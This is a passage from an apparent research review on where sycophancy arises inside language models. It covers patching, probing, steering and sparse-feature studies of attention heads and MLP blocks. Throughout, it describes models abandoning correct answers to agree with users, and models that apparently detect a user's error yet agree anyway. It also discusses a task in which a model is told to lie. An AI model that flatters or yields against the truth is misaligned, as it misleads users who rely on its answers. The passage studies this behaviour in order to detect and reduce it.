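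Unlike ROME, which edits MLP blocks to replace a single fact, pinpoint tuning changes attention heads to train a general habit, and tuning the located heads did work better than tuning random ones. Hase and colleagues also warn against extending their result to other kinds of knowledge, larger models or other methods. Still, the success of pinpoint tuning is only weak evidence that these 64 heads produce the apology in the model before tuning. The main evidence for that comes from patching and ablation. A closer test would train one head at a time and check whether a head's patching score predicts how much the training helps.

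### Heads specific to bare doubt

Chen, Ying and colleagues tested directly in Llama-3.1-8B whether the heads that respond to doubt also carry stated opinions, which ablation and tuning do not show. They compared two conversations. In both, the model first answers correctly and the user replies "I don't think that's right." The user then either names a wrong answer or asks "Are you sure?" As in their two-turn test of stated opinions, they patched each head in the layers up to the critical one from the first turn into the second.

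The heads' scores in the two conversations correlate at only r = 0.27, and four of the ten strongest heads are the same. Both conversations have two turns, so the number of turns can't explain the difference. Four is still far more than two random sets of ten heads would share, so some of the same early components probably respond to both kinds of pressure.

Some heads have opposite effects in the two settings. When the user states an opinion, their scores are negative, which means that undoing their response to the user makes the model agree more. When the user only expresses doubt, their scores are positive, and undoing the response restores the correct answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues suspected that these heads suppress the original answer once the user questions it, which would require some information about what that answer was. They trained linear probes on the heads' outputs and found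 that several strongly encode the correct answer in the second turn. Opinion heads, by contrast, mainly encode the answer the user named.

These findings are consistent with suppression but don't establish it. A probe can detect "D" in a head's output, but not whether the head lowers or raises D's logit. The patching score shows the direction of the effect, but only on the gap between D and the letter that replaced it, so a head that raises the new letter could get the same score. Reporting the two logits separately would show which of them the head changes. If the heads only suppress D, something else must determine which of A, B and C the model picks, since the user has suggested none of them.

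The researchers kept only questions that the model first got right, so the test also can't distinguish heads that suppress the correct answer from heads that suppress whatever the model said before. In the second case, the heads would also help the model withdraw a mistake, and ablating them would make it defend wrong answers as firmly as right ones. Running the same test on questions that the model first got wrong would distinguish these possibilities.

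Mistral-7B shows a similar split, with doubt and opinion engaging largely different heads, but only Llama provides evidence of heads that suppress the original answer. Gemma-2-9B provides no evidence either way because bare doubt changed its answer on just 0.8% of the questions that passed the screening, compared with 38.6% for Llama and 10.7% for Mistral. This left 12 usable examples, too few to analyze heads, so Chen, Ying and colleagues excluded the model from this part of the study. How Gemma resisted doubt is therefore unexplained. It may lack heads that suppress the original answer, or it may have them and something later in the model outweighs them.

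### Three modes of yielding to social pressure

*Gotta Catch them all* proposes three modes of sycophancy, divided by apparent motive rather than by what the user says. In the Passive Affiliative mode, the speaker agrees to keep a relationship warm. In Strategic Ingratiation, the speaker agrees and flatters to win approval. In the Defensive Conflict-Avoidant mode, the speaker agrees to escape a confrontation. The names come from research on human personality, and the paper doesn't claim that a model has such feelings.

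The study used Gemma-2-9B and 948 invented situations. In one, a patient's family insists on a treatment that the evidence doesn't support and asks the responder to "just agree". A system prompt told the model to play either a person with one of the three motives or a balanced, honest person. Two personas facing the same situation produced almost identical activations, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so the researchers subtracted the honest persona's activations and studied the difference.

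Linear probes told the modes apart perfectly at all six layers sampled. The earliest of these was layer 14, so the distinction may arise before it. The written replies were much harder to tell apart. A language model that read only the text identified the correct condition 57.8% of the time. There were five conditions, including an explicitly anti-sycophantic persona.

Each mode had its own system prompt, so a probe could have achieved perfect separation by detecting which description the model had read. As a check, the researchers wrote 80 scenarios without personas, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones, and new probes separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode still had its own kind of situation (a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of promotion or belonging, or a hostile person threatening retaliation), so the new probes may have recognised the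 situation instead. The researchers concede that the separation may reflect regularities in the text.

In a harder test, the researchers applied the probes trained on personas to these new scenarios. The probes did little better than chance (33%) until the researchers corrected for a general shift between the two sets of activations. Accuracy then reached 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. So the two sets of prompts have something in common, most clearly at layer 22.

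The evidence from attention heads is more uneven across the modes. The researchers ablated each of the 96 heads in the six layers and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For 26 heads, the change in the Passive Affiliative mode was at least 1.5 times the average change in the other two modes. No head met this threshold for either of the other modes, which seem to use heads that all three share.

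Some of the Passive Affiliative heads also depend on one another. Ablating heads 3 and 9 of layer 22 together had 1.74 times the summed effect of ablating each separately. Ablating other pairs, such as heads 10 and 11 of the same layer, had much less effect than the sum, which is consistent with redundancy. But ablating the ten most important heads at once produced only 4.4% of the effect of removing a whole layer's output, so if these heads form a circuit, it accounts for a small part of the behaviour.

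It may also be partly an artefact of the measure. All six heads in layer 22 for which the paper gives detailed results have their largest effect in the Passive Affiliative mode, including one that the paper describes as general. Perhaps the first word of a warm reply is easier to disturb, whichever head the experimenter removes. Dividing each head's effect by the average effect of ablation in that mode would show how many of the 26 still stand out.

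### Whether there is one sycophancy circuit

The three-mode study is only indirect evidence about sycophantic agreement. Most of its situations have no correct answer, and the model was instructed to play an agreeable character. A head that helps the model sound warm may not contribute to its giving up a correct answer. The comparison between doubt and opinion is better evidence against a single circuit, because the early heads involved are largely different even though the questions and most of the conversation are the same.

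The tuning experiments also hint at this, but more weakly. Chen, Huang and colleagues tested their tuned Llama-2-13B on survey questions in which the user describes their own views. The model had learned to defend its answers when a user merely expressed doubt, but it still sided with the user 81.3% of the time, down from 83.5% before training. Full tuning gave 80.7%, so training the wrong heads can't be the reason the drop was so small. However, the training had only taught the model to defend correct answers, and these survey questions have no correct answer.

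Answer retrieval is the step that different kinds of pressure are most likely to share, but it isn't specific to sycophancy. The parts that respond specifically to the user come earlier, and they differ depending on what the user says. Llama-3.1-8B will therefore probably still give in to "Are you sure?" at least some of the time after its opinion heads are ablated. Ablating each set of heads and testing the model under the other kind of pressure would show how often.

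## Probing and steering the residual stream, MLP blocks and heads

Patching one component at a time requires a separate model run for every component on every question. Probing takes much less compute, because a researcher can store the activations of all components in one run and train a small classifier on each. The researcher can then use the direction a classifier learns to steer the model. Genadi and colleagues did both for bare doubt in two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They found the signal at almost every location they probed, but steering worked best on a few attention heads in the middle layers.

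### From a classifier to an intervention

The input to a probe is an activation vector $h$ from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 15, the output of that layer's MLP block, or the output of a single head. The label $y$ is 1 if the model gave up a correct answer after the challenge and 0 if it kept it. The probe then computes

$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

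where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the vector $w$ and the number $b$, and leaves the language model as it was. The probe's accuracy on dialogues outside the training set measures how well a straight boundary separates the two kinds of activation.

The vector $w$ has as many entries as $h$, so it is also a direction in activation space, the one along which the predicted probability of sycophancy rises fastest. Steering adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

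$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha \, s \, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The experimenter chooses the strength $\alpha$, and $s$ sets the scale. In the earlier method this formula follows, $s$ is the standard deviation of the activations along $w$. If $s = 0.5$ and $\alpha = -10$, the activation moves 5 units away from the sycophantic side, and later layers compute their outputs from the changed vector.

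A probe can be useful without any steering if it predicts sycophancy well. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* applied a probe to a reward model, which scores replies during training, and penalised replies that the probe marked as sycophantic.

### What steering changed in two small models

In Gemma, probe accuracy was already high in the early layers, and it reached 99.6% in the residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3% in the MLP blocks at around layer 10. When Genadi and colleagues probed each attention head separately, only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave accurate probes. In Llama, the signal was concentrated in even fewer heads.

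They ranked all the heads by probe accuracy, steered the best $k$ together, and searched over $k$ and $\alpha$. As baselines, they used a push in a random direction and a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly with incorrect statements. The table shows accuracy after the user's challenge and the sycophancy rate on TruthfulQA, both in percent.

| Intervention | Gemma: accuracy after challenge | Gemma: sycophancy rate | Llama: accuracy after challenge | Llama: sycophancy rate |
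|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 40.7 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| System prompt | 48.1 | 40.7 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, heads | 42.7 | 45.1 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Random direction, MLP | 45.1 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 44.7 |
| Probe direction, heads | 53.6 | 34.4 | 49.3 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, MLP | 39.6 | 43.9 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 46.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 44.2 |

Steering Llama's heads lowered its sycophancy rate by almost 27 points. Steering in random directions also lowered the rate, by 7 to 9 points, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Steering the MLP blocks or the residual stream worked no better than steering in random directions.

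The Gemma result is much weaker than it looks in the table. Nearly all percentages in the paper are multiples of 1/164, which suggests a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If so, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama abandoned 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it.

After the challenge, steered Gemma was right on 18 more questions than unsteered Gemma. It kept 8 correct answers that it would otherwise have lost and corrected 10 more of its own mistakes. In Llama, the whole gain came from keeping correct answers. Steering the heads didn't make Llama generally stubborn, since it still corrected 18 of its initial errors, compared with 20 without steering.

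Genadi and colleagues later steered the same number of heads at the same strength on a different split of the questions, with a different language model as judge. Accuracy after the challenge rose by 9.7 points in Gemma but only 3.6 in Llama, where it had risen by 12.1 in the main experiment. The size of the Llama effect may therefore depend a lot on the test questions or on which model judges the answers.

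The directions learned on TruthfulQA also transferred only partly to two other sets of questions, MMLU and the science questions of the ARC benchmark. These are sycophancy rates in percent:

| Intervention | Gemma, MMLU | Gemma, ARC | Llama, MMLU | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 52.4 | 63.9 | 53.4 |
| System prompt | 52.1 | 53.8 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Random direction, heads | 53.8 | 52.6 | 61.9 | 51.8 |
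| Probe direction, heads | 44.4 | 51.5 | 58.8 | 46.7 |

The largest reduction is under 8 points, and Gemma hardly changed on ARC. For Llama on MMLU, a sentence in the system prompt worked as well as steering. If these heads controlled how the models respond to doubt in general, a change of subject matter should not weaken the effect this much. But the steering direction may depend on the subject even if the heads don't, and the test can't separate these two explanations.

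### Why an accurate probe can give a useless direction

A probe is trained to separate two sets of activations using whatever distinguishes them best. Suppose a component's output has two coordinates. The first helps determine whether the model gives in, while no later component uses the second. The first averages +1 in sycophantic dialogues and −1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1, so a probe on this coordinate alone would be right 84% of the time. The second has the same averages but a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it separates the two sets perfectly.

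A probe trained on both coordinates puts about 100 times as much weight on the second. The probe is nearly 100% accurate, but steering along its direction does almost nothing because it mostly changes the second coordinate, which is a by-product. Adding more examples doesn't help. A probe trained on the first coordinate would be less accurate but would give a much better steering direction.

This may partly explain why the MLP and residual-stream directions failed. The failure concerns only one direction per layer, so another direction in the same place might work, and the MLP blocks may still play a part. Steering several MLP blocks at once gave worse results. Steering four blocks in Llama lowered accuracy before any challenge from 51.8% to 41.5% and turned some outputs into repetitive nonsense such as "Einstein, but Einstein...".

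Successfully steering the heads also doesn't show that they produce sycophancy when nobody steers them. Ablating or patching the same heads would test that. Components write to the residual stream by adding to it, so in a standard transformer such as Llama, adding a vector to a head's output has the same effect as adding a transformed version of that vector directly to the stream at that layer. Steering ten heads in five layers therefore amounts to adding one vector to the residual stream at each of those five layers. The comparison shows that the directions learned from heads work better for steering, perhaps partly because the additions were spread over several layers and the experimenters could tune the number of heads.

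Genadi and colleagues also tried a non-linear probe, a small network with one hidden layer. It detected sycophancy accurately in more heads than the linear probe did, but steering along the weights of its final layer lowered Gemma's accuracy after the challenge from 36.0% to 32.9%, while steering along the linear direction raised it to 45.7%. Counting every head where a more powerful probe detects sycophancy as a location would therefore produce a longer and less useful list.

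### Tokens that give the answer away

When a user only expresses doubt, a probe should detect that the model is about to give in. If the probe uses activations from the model's reply, it may only detect that the model has apologised. Genadi and colleagues don't state which token positions their probes use in the paper or its appendices, but their printed examples suggest that the positions are in the reply.

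In one pair, both dialogues contain the same question about dinosaurs, the same correct first answer and the same challenge. The sycophantic dialogue then continues with "My apologies" and the other with "I understand your doubt". A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of the challenge are identical in both dialogues, and no probe could separate them there. If the training data consists of such pairs, a probe could reach 99.6% accuracy only on tokens of the reply, where the wording differs. The high accuracy in early layers is consistent with this, since the token embeddings are enough to identify an apology.

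The attention analysis raises the same problem. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes put most of their attention on the user's disagreement and the model's own apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread theirs over the whole dialogue. The researchers measured this attention from the tokens of the apology and the second answer, so heads that track the tone of the current reply would show the same pattern as the most accurate heads even if they played no part in the choice of answer.

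The steered outputs are some evidence against so simple an explanation. In the dinosaur example, steered Gemma still opens by apologising and telling the user that they are right to question it, and then repeats its correct answer. Steering changed the answer without removing the apology. (It doesn't always help. Asked about the colour of ancient statues, unsteered Gemma kept to muted earth tones after the challenge, and steered Gemma moved to a whitish finish, which is further from the truth.)

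The usual check is to train a second classifier on the text alone. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, did this for four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The probes had to detect sentences in that reasoning that commit the model to the user's wrong answer. The text-only classifier used word frequencies, with common words given less weight. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, so guessing scores 50%.

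| Model | Activation probe | Text only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 points |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 points |

In three of the four models, a word count does about as well as the probe or better. With stricter definitions of a committing sentence, the probes lead by 3 to 5 points in the Qwen models, but the text still accounts for most of what the probes can detect.

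Duszenko goes too far in taking the lead in Llama as confirmation that sycophancy there is an internal state the text doesn't show. An activation at the end of a sentence can carry information from the whole conversation, including the question and the user's suggestion, while a word count ignores even word order. A language model that reads everything written so far would be a fairer text-only baseline.

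The explanation for Falcon is also doubtful. Falcon combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a separate running state, and Duszenko proposes that the model keeps its sycophantic context there, where the probes can't detect it. The paper supports this by describing Falcon's layer 34 as exactly at chance, but its main results give 79.3% for a probe at the same layer. A non-linear model trained on Falcon's residual stream also explained 58% of the variation in how strongly Falcon favoured the correct answer over the user's, while a linear one explained 14%. Much of the information therefore seems to be in the residual stream, in a form that a linear probe can't use.

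### Agreement that builds up while the model reasons

The conversations in this study put more pressure on the model than a single stated opinion does. Over several turns, the user talks about a worry or a loss, then asks a science question and suggests a wrong answer. In one, the user says a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, and later asks which geological events are most common at tectonic plate boundaries. The correct answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation.

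To find the sentence that commits the model, Duszenko cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and lets the model finish it 20 times. If $A_k$ is the share of these continuations that end in the correct answer after the first $k$ sentences, the importance of sentence $k$ is

$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = A_{k-1} - A_k$$

Suppose 16 of 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 5 of 20 after it. The sentence's importance is $0.80 - 0.25 = 0.55$, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5, so it counts as a sycophantic anchor. In the tsunami case, the model at first favours earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentions the destroyed village and shifts towards tidal waves. The log ratio of the two answers' probabilities drops from +5.4 to −2.4.

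Anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. Probes became more accurate closer to the anchor. At the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, their balanced accuracy was 55% in Llama and 63% to 68% in the other models. By the end of the anchor it was between 73% and 78%, and the rise was steepest over the last five tokens. Duszenko concludes that the prompt doesn't determine the outcome and that sycophancy builds up during generation.

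The rollouts support this better than the probes do. All sentences in one chain of reasoning share the same prompt, so the activation at the prompt's last token is the same for anchor sentences and other sentences. A probe there can't distinguish them, even if the prompt has already made agreement nearly certain. Over the last tokens, the probe also has access to the anchor's own words. A better test of the prompt would be to check whether its activations predict the final answer.

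The rollouts avoid both problems because they measure how often the model ends up right. The counts for Llama are odd, though. The paper lists 1,462 sycophantic anchors, but its other figures imply that at most about 140 chains contain a strong anchor. Each of those chains would need about ten drops in accuracy of 50 points or more, which is possible only if accuracy kept recovering in between. Either the reasoning swings back and forth a great deal or the labels don't quite follow the definition.

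If the build-up is real, locating sycophancy in a reasoning model requires a token position as well as a layer. An attention head might carry the user's suggestion into an early sentence, and heads at the final answer might then attend to that sentence instead of the user's message. Patching the final token would identify the later heads but miss the earlier one, even though the decision happened hundreds of tokens before. The patching results for opinion heads come from prompts that ask for an answer letter immediately, so it isn't clear how well they apply to models that reason first. The anchor study doesn't settle this, since it probes the last quarter of the layers and doesn't patch any component.

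### MLP blocks

There is little evidence on MLP blocks. Probes easily detect sycophancy in Gemma's MLP blocks, but steering the blocks along a probe's direction did not reduce it. When Halawi and colleagues gave models false examples, removing late MLP blocks recovered much less accuracy than removing late attention heads. Both results suggest that MLP blocks are not mainly responsible for sycophancy, but the first comes from only one choice of steering direction, and the second concerns a different kind of imitation.

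Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, examined MLP blocks more directly in Qwen2.5-72B, which has 80 layers. The paper focuses on "shared heads", which respond strongly both to a user's false claim and to a false statement on its own. This model has 48 of them, in layers 50 to 79. If MLP blocks affect agreement by feeding these heads, a block with a large effect on the heads should also have a large effect on the reply.

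Pandey ablated 16 MLP blocks one at a time, eight before layer 50 and eight from layer 50 onwards, on 100 prompts in which the user states a wrong opinion. For each block, the experiment measured the change in the shared heads' output along a sycophancy direction, and the change in the gap between the logits for agreeing and disagreeing. Four of the blocks show the range of results:

| Ablated MLP block | Change in the shared heads' output | Change in the logit gap |
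|---|---|---|
| Layer 40 | −0.67 | +0.16 |
| Layer 62 | −0.40 | +4.03 |
| Layer 70 | +0.09 | −1.72 |
| Layer 78 | +0.36 | +4.70 |

Fourteen of the 16 MLP blocks had a detectable effect on the shared heads, but the size of a block's effect on those heads didn't predict its effect on the reply (ρ = −0.21, p = 0.43). Pandey infers that MLP blocks influence agreement by several routes, and that some late blocks probably write to the output directly.

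That is likely, and depth alone would produce much of the pattern. The block in layer 78 can affect only the shared heads in the last layer, and its output reaches the logits almost unchanged because only one layer follows it. The block in layer 40 can influence all 48 shared heads, but its effect on the reply has to pass through 39 more layers, where other components may compensate. With only 16 blocks, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.3.

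Ablating block 62 or 78 made the model lean strongly towards agreeing, so in the intact model these blocks push towards disagreement when the user is wrong. They may do the same when the user is right, but the test includes no such prompts, and a block that always pushes towards "no" would produce the same results. Finding MLP blocks that matter specifically for sycophancy would require a control like the label swap that separated opinion heads from answer retrieval heads.

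### Weighting all heads together

*CAUSM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes probing and path patching, the methods used in most of these searches, for treating component outputs as independent of one another. Probing also needs a classifier for every head, and path patching needs prompts that state the user's preference explicitly.

The objection about independence is partly right, because testing heads one at a time can miss how they interact. Suppose one head carries the user's letter and another carries the letter the model would have chosen. Detecting a conflict requires both letters, so a probe on either head alone would do no better than chance. Ablation has a different problem with redundant heads, since removing either one alone makes it seem unnecessary. But a single-head test doesn't have to assume independence. It can correctly measure what one head encodes, or the effect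 of removing only that head. The mistake is to add up these results as if the heads didn't interact.

Li and colleagues instead learn weights for all heads at once. They start from a causal diagram that divides a prompt into the user's preference and general knowledge, and the model's internal representation into a causal part and a spurious part. They prove that, if the diagram is right, the preference adds no information about the correct answer once the causal part is known. They can optimise for this property because a representation that includes the spurious part lacks it.

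They can't calculate this condition exactly, so they replace it with a comparison of losses. The model's own weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the head weights $W$:

$$\min_W \max_{\bar{X}} \; L(W; X) + \gamma \, \big| L(W; X) - L(W; \bar{X}) \big|$$

Here $L$ is the usual training loss, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. $X$ is the preference in the prompt, $\bar{X}$ is a replacement for it, and $\gamma$ weights the second term. Training alternates between finding the replacement that changes the loss most and adjusting the head weights to shrink that change while keeping the answers accurate. The researchers then rank the heads by their weights and either remove the top ones or steer them. To steer a head, they subtract from it a multiple of the difference between its activations under $X$ and $\bar{X}$.

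They compared the rankings on Llama-2-7B-Chat by removing ten heads at a time. The TruthfulQA prompts contained weak opinions for or against a correct or an incorrect answer, in four wordings such as "I think the answer is..., but I'm really not sure".

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst wording |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| Remove heads ranked by linear probes | 44.7% | 23.8% |
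| Remove heads ranked by path patching | 45.7% | 25.4% |
| Remove heads ranked by learned weights | 47.2% | 31.0% |
| Steer heads ranked by learned weights | 48.1% | 32.5% |

The averages are close, but on the worst wording the learned weights gained almost 8 points while the probe ranking gained less than 1. This fits the other evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of what a head does. When the researchers tested the same heads on "Are you sure?", the learned weights did better on most question sets. Path patching did marginally better on free-form TruthfulQA (42.1% against 41.9%), which the researchers suggest is because it selects heads by comparing this kind of challenge.

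The method is better for choosing which heads to intervene on, but it isn't clearly better for locating sycophancy. If two heads do the same job, training may lower the weight of either or both, so a head's weight doesn't measure its role in the original model. The main comparison also leaves out ten random heads, which matters because Chen, Huang and colleagues got most of their improvement from training random heads. The method works best when the search for $\bar{X}$ starts from an instruction to give an objective, factual response, so its best results still depend on an explicit prompt.

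The penalty also has a drawback. It pushes the loss to be the same whatever the user prefers, so it discourages the model from using correct suggestions just as much as wrong ones. Two of the four wordings favour the right answer, but the averages don't show whether accuracy on those fell.

### Sparse features

Attention heads and MLP blocks may be the wrong units to study, since one head can serve several functions. Sparse autoencoders provide smaller units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express an activation vector as a sum of a few "features", which are directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing, and an experimenter could remove the features that matter for sycophancy without removing the rest of a head's output.

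Pandey used existing feature dictionaries for four models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families to compare two tasks. In the sycophancy task, the user states a wrong or a correct answer and asks whether it is right. In the other task, the model judges whether a statement is true. For each task, Pandey selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between two kinds of prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tasks shared 41 of their 100 features, while fewer than one would be expected by chance. In the other three models, they shared between 21 and 38.

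In a control comparison, the sycophancy task also shared 24 features with a task about whether film reviews are positive or negative, and the true-or-false task shared 32 with it. Many of the shared features may therefore respond to evaluation of any kind. Pandey accepts this but argues that the larger overlap of 41 still points to an emphasis on factual correctness.

The feature results so far add little to locating sycophancy. They come from only one or two layers per model, so they cannot show how the results change across layers, and Pandey did not remove or steer any individual feature to see whether the reply changed. The prompts in the sycophancy task are also labeled by whether the user is right, not by whether the model gives in, so a feature that detects false claims would rank highly even in a model that never agreed with one.

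## Heads shared between detecting a falsehood and agreeing with it

When a model agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may have failed to detect the mistake, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey calls the first possibility blind agreement and the second registered-but-overridden, and argues for the second from experiments on twelve open-weight models. How to fix the behaviour depends on which explanation is right. A model that agrees blindly has to get better at detecting errors, while one that has registered the error already contains a signal that an engineer could monitor or strengthen.

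Pandey looks for this signal in the attention heads, reasoning that if a model treats a user's mistake like any other false statement, it should process both with the same heads.

### Ranking the heads twice

The method compares the same two tasks as Pandey's work on sparse features. In the sycophancy task, the user says "I believe the answer to [a question] is [an answer]. Am I correct?", and the answer is wrong in half of the prompts. Pandey calls the other task "lying", but it only asks whether a statement is true or false. Both tasks use TriviaQA but share no questions, so a head can't rank highly for both just because it responds to a particular topic, such as Sydney.

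Each head then gets a score for how much its output depends on whether the user is right:

$$w_{l,h} = \big\lVert W_O^{l,h}\,\big(\bar{v}_{l,h}^{+} - \bar{v}_{l,h}^{-}\big) \big\rVert$$

Here $\bar{v}^{+}$ is the average of what head $h$ in layer $l$ gathers at the last token of the wrong-opinion prompts, and $\bar{v}^{-}$ is the same average for the right-opinion prompts. The matrix $W_O$ turns what the head gathers into what it writes to the residual stream. For example, a head whose average output is (3, 1) when the user is wrong and (0, 1) when the user is right scores 3. The same calculation with false and true statements gives the second ranking.

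Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads. Pandey takes the top 15 from each ranking (the square root of 208, rounded up). The two lists share 13 heads, while two random lists of 15 would share about one on average (15 × 15 / 208).

| Model | Heads | Length of each list | Shared | Share of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 26 | 16 | 62% |
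| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 32 | 24 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 | 66% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1,024 | 32 | 23 | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 74% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,472 | 39 | 26 | 67% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,560 | 51 | 30 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 79% |

The overlap ranges from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The two tasks share more heads than they would just from using the same layers. Pandey shuffled the heads within each layer, which keeps the number of important heads per layer, and the real overlap was far above the shuffled one in all eight models tested this way. With questions from another dataset, Natural Questions, Gemma-2-2B again shared 13 of 15 heads, and its head scores correlated with the original ones at about 0.99.

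However, a baseline of one shared head in 15 is too low. The score measures length, so a head that writes long vectors can rank highly for almost any contrast. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that requires no judgement of correctness, Gemma-2-2B still shared 5 of 15 heads. An overlap of 13 is still large, but it is less than three times this new baseline, compared with twelve times the old one.

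Ranking heads by the length of the vectors they write can be misleading, as it is for Gemma-3-27B, which Pandey left out of the main comparison. The heads in its first layer write vectors about 100 times as long as those in other layers, and they dominate both rankings. The two lists share 8 of 15 heads, about 70 times the number expected by chance, but the vectors that the leading heads write in one task have almost no direction in common with those they write in the other (average cosine similarity of 0.06).

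Pandey measured this similarity for the top 20 heads in each of six models. It averaged 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B but only 0.43 to 0.56 in the others, and in several models a few heads wrote in partly opposite directions on the two tasks. The two tasks therefore share heads more fully than they share the signal those heads write. The most quoted results come from Gemma-2-2B, where the evidence for a shared signal is strongest.

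### The connections between heads

Pandey also used path patching to compare the connections, or edges, through which the heads act. An edge runs from one head to another or from a head straight to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 edges in the sycophancy task correlate with their effects in the true-or-false task at r = 0.993. In Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, the correlation is also 0.993, across 229 edges.

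In a third task, which tests lying, the prompt tells the model that it is a dishonest assistant and should assert a wrong answer, while the control prompt asks for a truthful one. The edge effects in this task correlate with those in the other two at 0.973 and 0.996 in Gemma-2-2B, and at 0.988 to 0.995 in Phi-4, although the Phi-4 comparison covers only 38 edges.

These correlations are very high, but a few strong edges can produce a Pearson correlation near 1. Suppose 270 edges have effects close to zero in both tasks and five have large effects in both. The correlation will be almost perfect even if the 270 small effects are unrelated. The comparison also includes only edges that all the tasks share, so it leaves out any edge that matters in only one of them. The head rankings agree less well here. Gemma-2-2B's lists for sycophancy and instructed lying share only 6 of 15 heads, one more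 than in the control without a correctness judgement.

For more models, Pandey reports the ratio of the effect restored by edges from shared heads to the effect restored by edges from other heads. For sycophancy, this ratio is 4 in Gemma-2-9B, 22 in Mistral-7B and 2,248 in Llama-3.3-70B. A ratio can be this large because the other heads restore almost nothing, even if the shared heads restore little. If shared heads restore 2% of an effect and other heads restore 0.001%, the ratio is 2,000 and 98% of the effect is still unexplained. Patching the whole set of shared heads in Llama-3.3-70B restored about 13% of the gap between the two runs. Phi-4 is better evidence, because edges from its shared heads restored 90% to 102% of the gap in all three tasks.

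### What both rankings measure

Chen and colleagues object that the shared heads "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion". Both kinds of prompt in the sycophancy task contain an opinion, and only its truth differs. If a head carries the user's opinion in the same way whether it is right or wrong, its averages for the two kinds of prompt are nearly the same, so its score is close to zero. Chen and colleagues instead found the opinion heads by comparing prompts with and without an opinion.

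The averaging makes the difference even larger. Suppose a head writes a different vector for each answer a user names, such as one for Sydney and another for Charlotte Brontë. Over 200 questions these vectors mostly cancel, so the head scores low however much it influences each reply. Only a head that writes something similar whenever the user is wrong can score highly. This method therefore tends to miss opinion heads, which encode the answer the user named.

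So both rankings select heads that respond to truth, and we would expect them to overlap. The overlap is compatible with Pandey's hypothesis that the model registers a user's error as it registers other falsehoods. But it doesn't show that these heads are involved in giving in to the user, since even a model that never gave in could have the same top heads in both rankings. Llama-3.3-70B agrees with a wrong opinion only 3.5% of the time, yet 51 of its top 72 heads are shared.

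The shared heads may represent a positive or negative answer rather than truth. One task ends in "yes" or "no" and the other in "true" or "false", and the scores come from the last token before that answer. Pandey projected the shared direction onto the vocabulary. In Gemma, words such as "neither", "none" and "nothing" were at one end, and "yup", "agreed" and "yes" were at the other. Qwen had Chinese words with similar meanings. A head that pushes the model towards "no" would produce this pattern and rank highly on both tasks, because both require a negative answer when the content is false.

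Chen and colleagues separated opinion heads from answer retrieval heads by swapping the labels of the choices. A similar control here would have the user ask "Am I wrong?", so that the right reply to a false claim begins with "yes". A head that detects falsehood should respond as before, while a head that writes the verdict should reverse its response. Pandey's comparison with film reviews and topics also found much less overlap. This is weak evidence against a head that writes any kind of verdict, but "positive" and "negative" may not need the same output as "yes" and "no".

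Even if the signal does represent falsehood, it probably arises before these heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the leading shared heads attend to much the same tokens whether the user is right or wrong, mainly punctuation and template words such as "Am" and "correct". Those tokens already carry the information about the error, and the heads pass it on to the final token.

### A smaller overlap under patching

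The score also doesn't measure whether a head's output affects the answer. Pandey tested this by patching heads one at a time in three models. For each of the two tasks, Pandey took a head's activation from a run with a correct answer and put it into a run with a wrong one. Pandey then compared the 15 heads with the largest effects on the model's logits.

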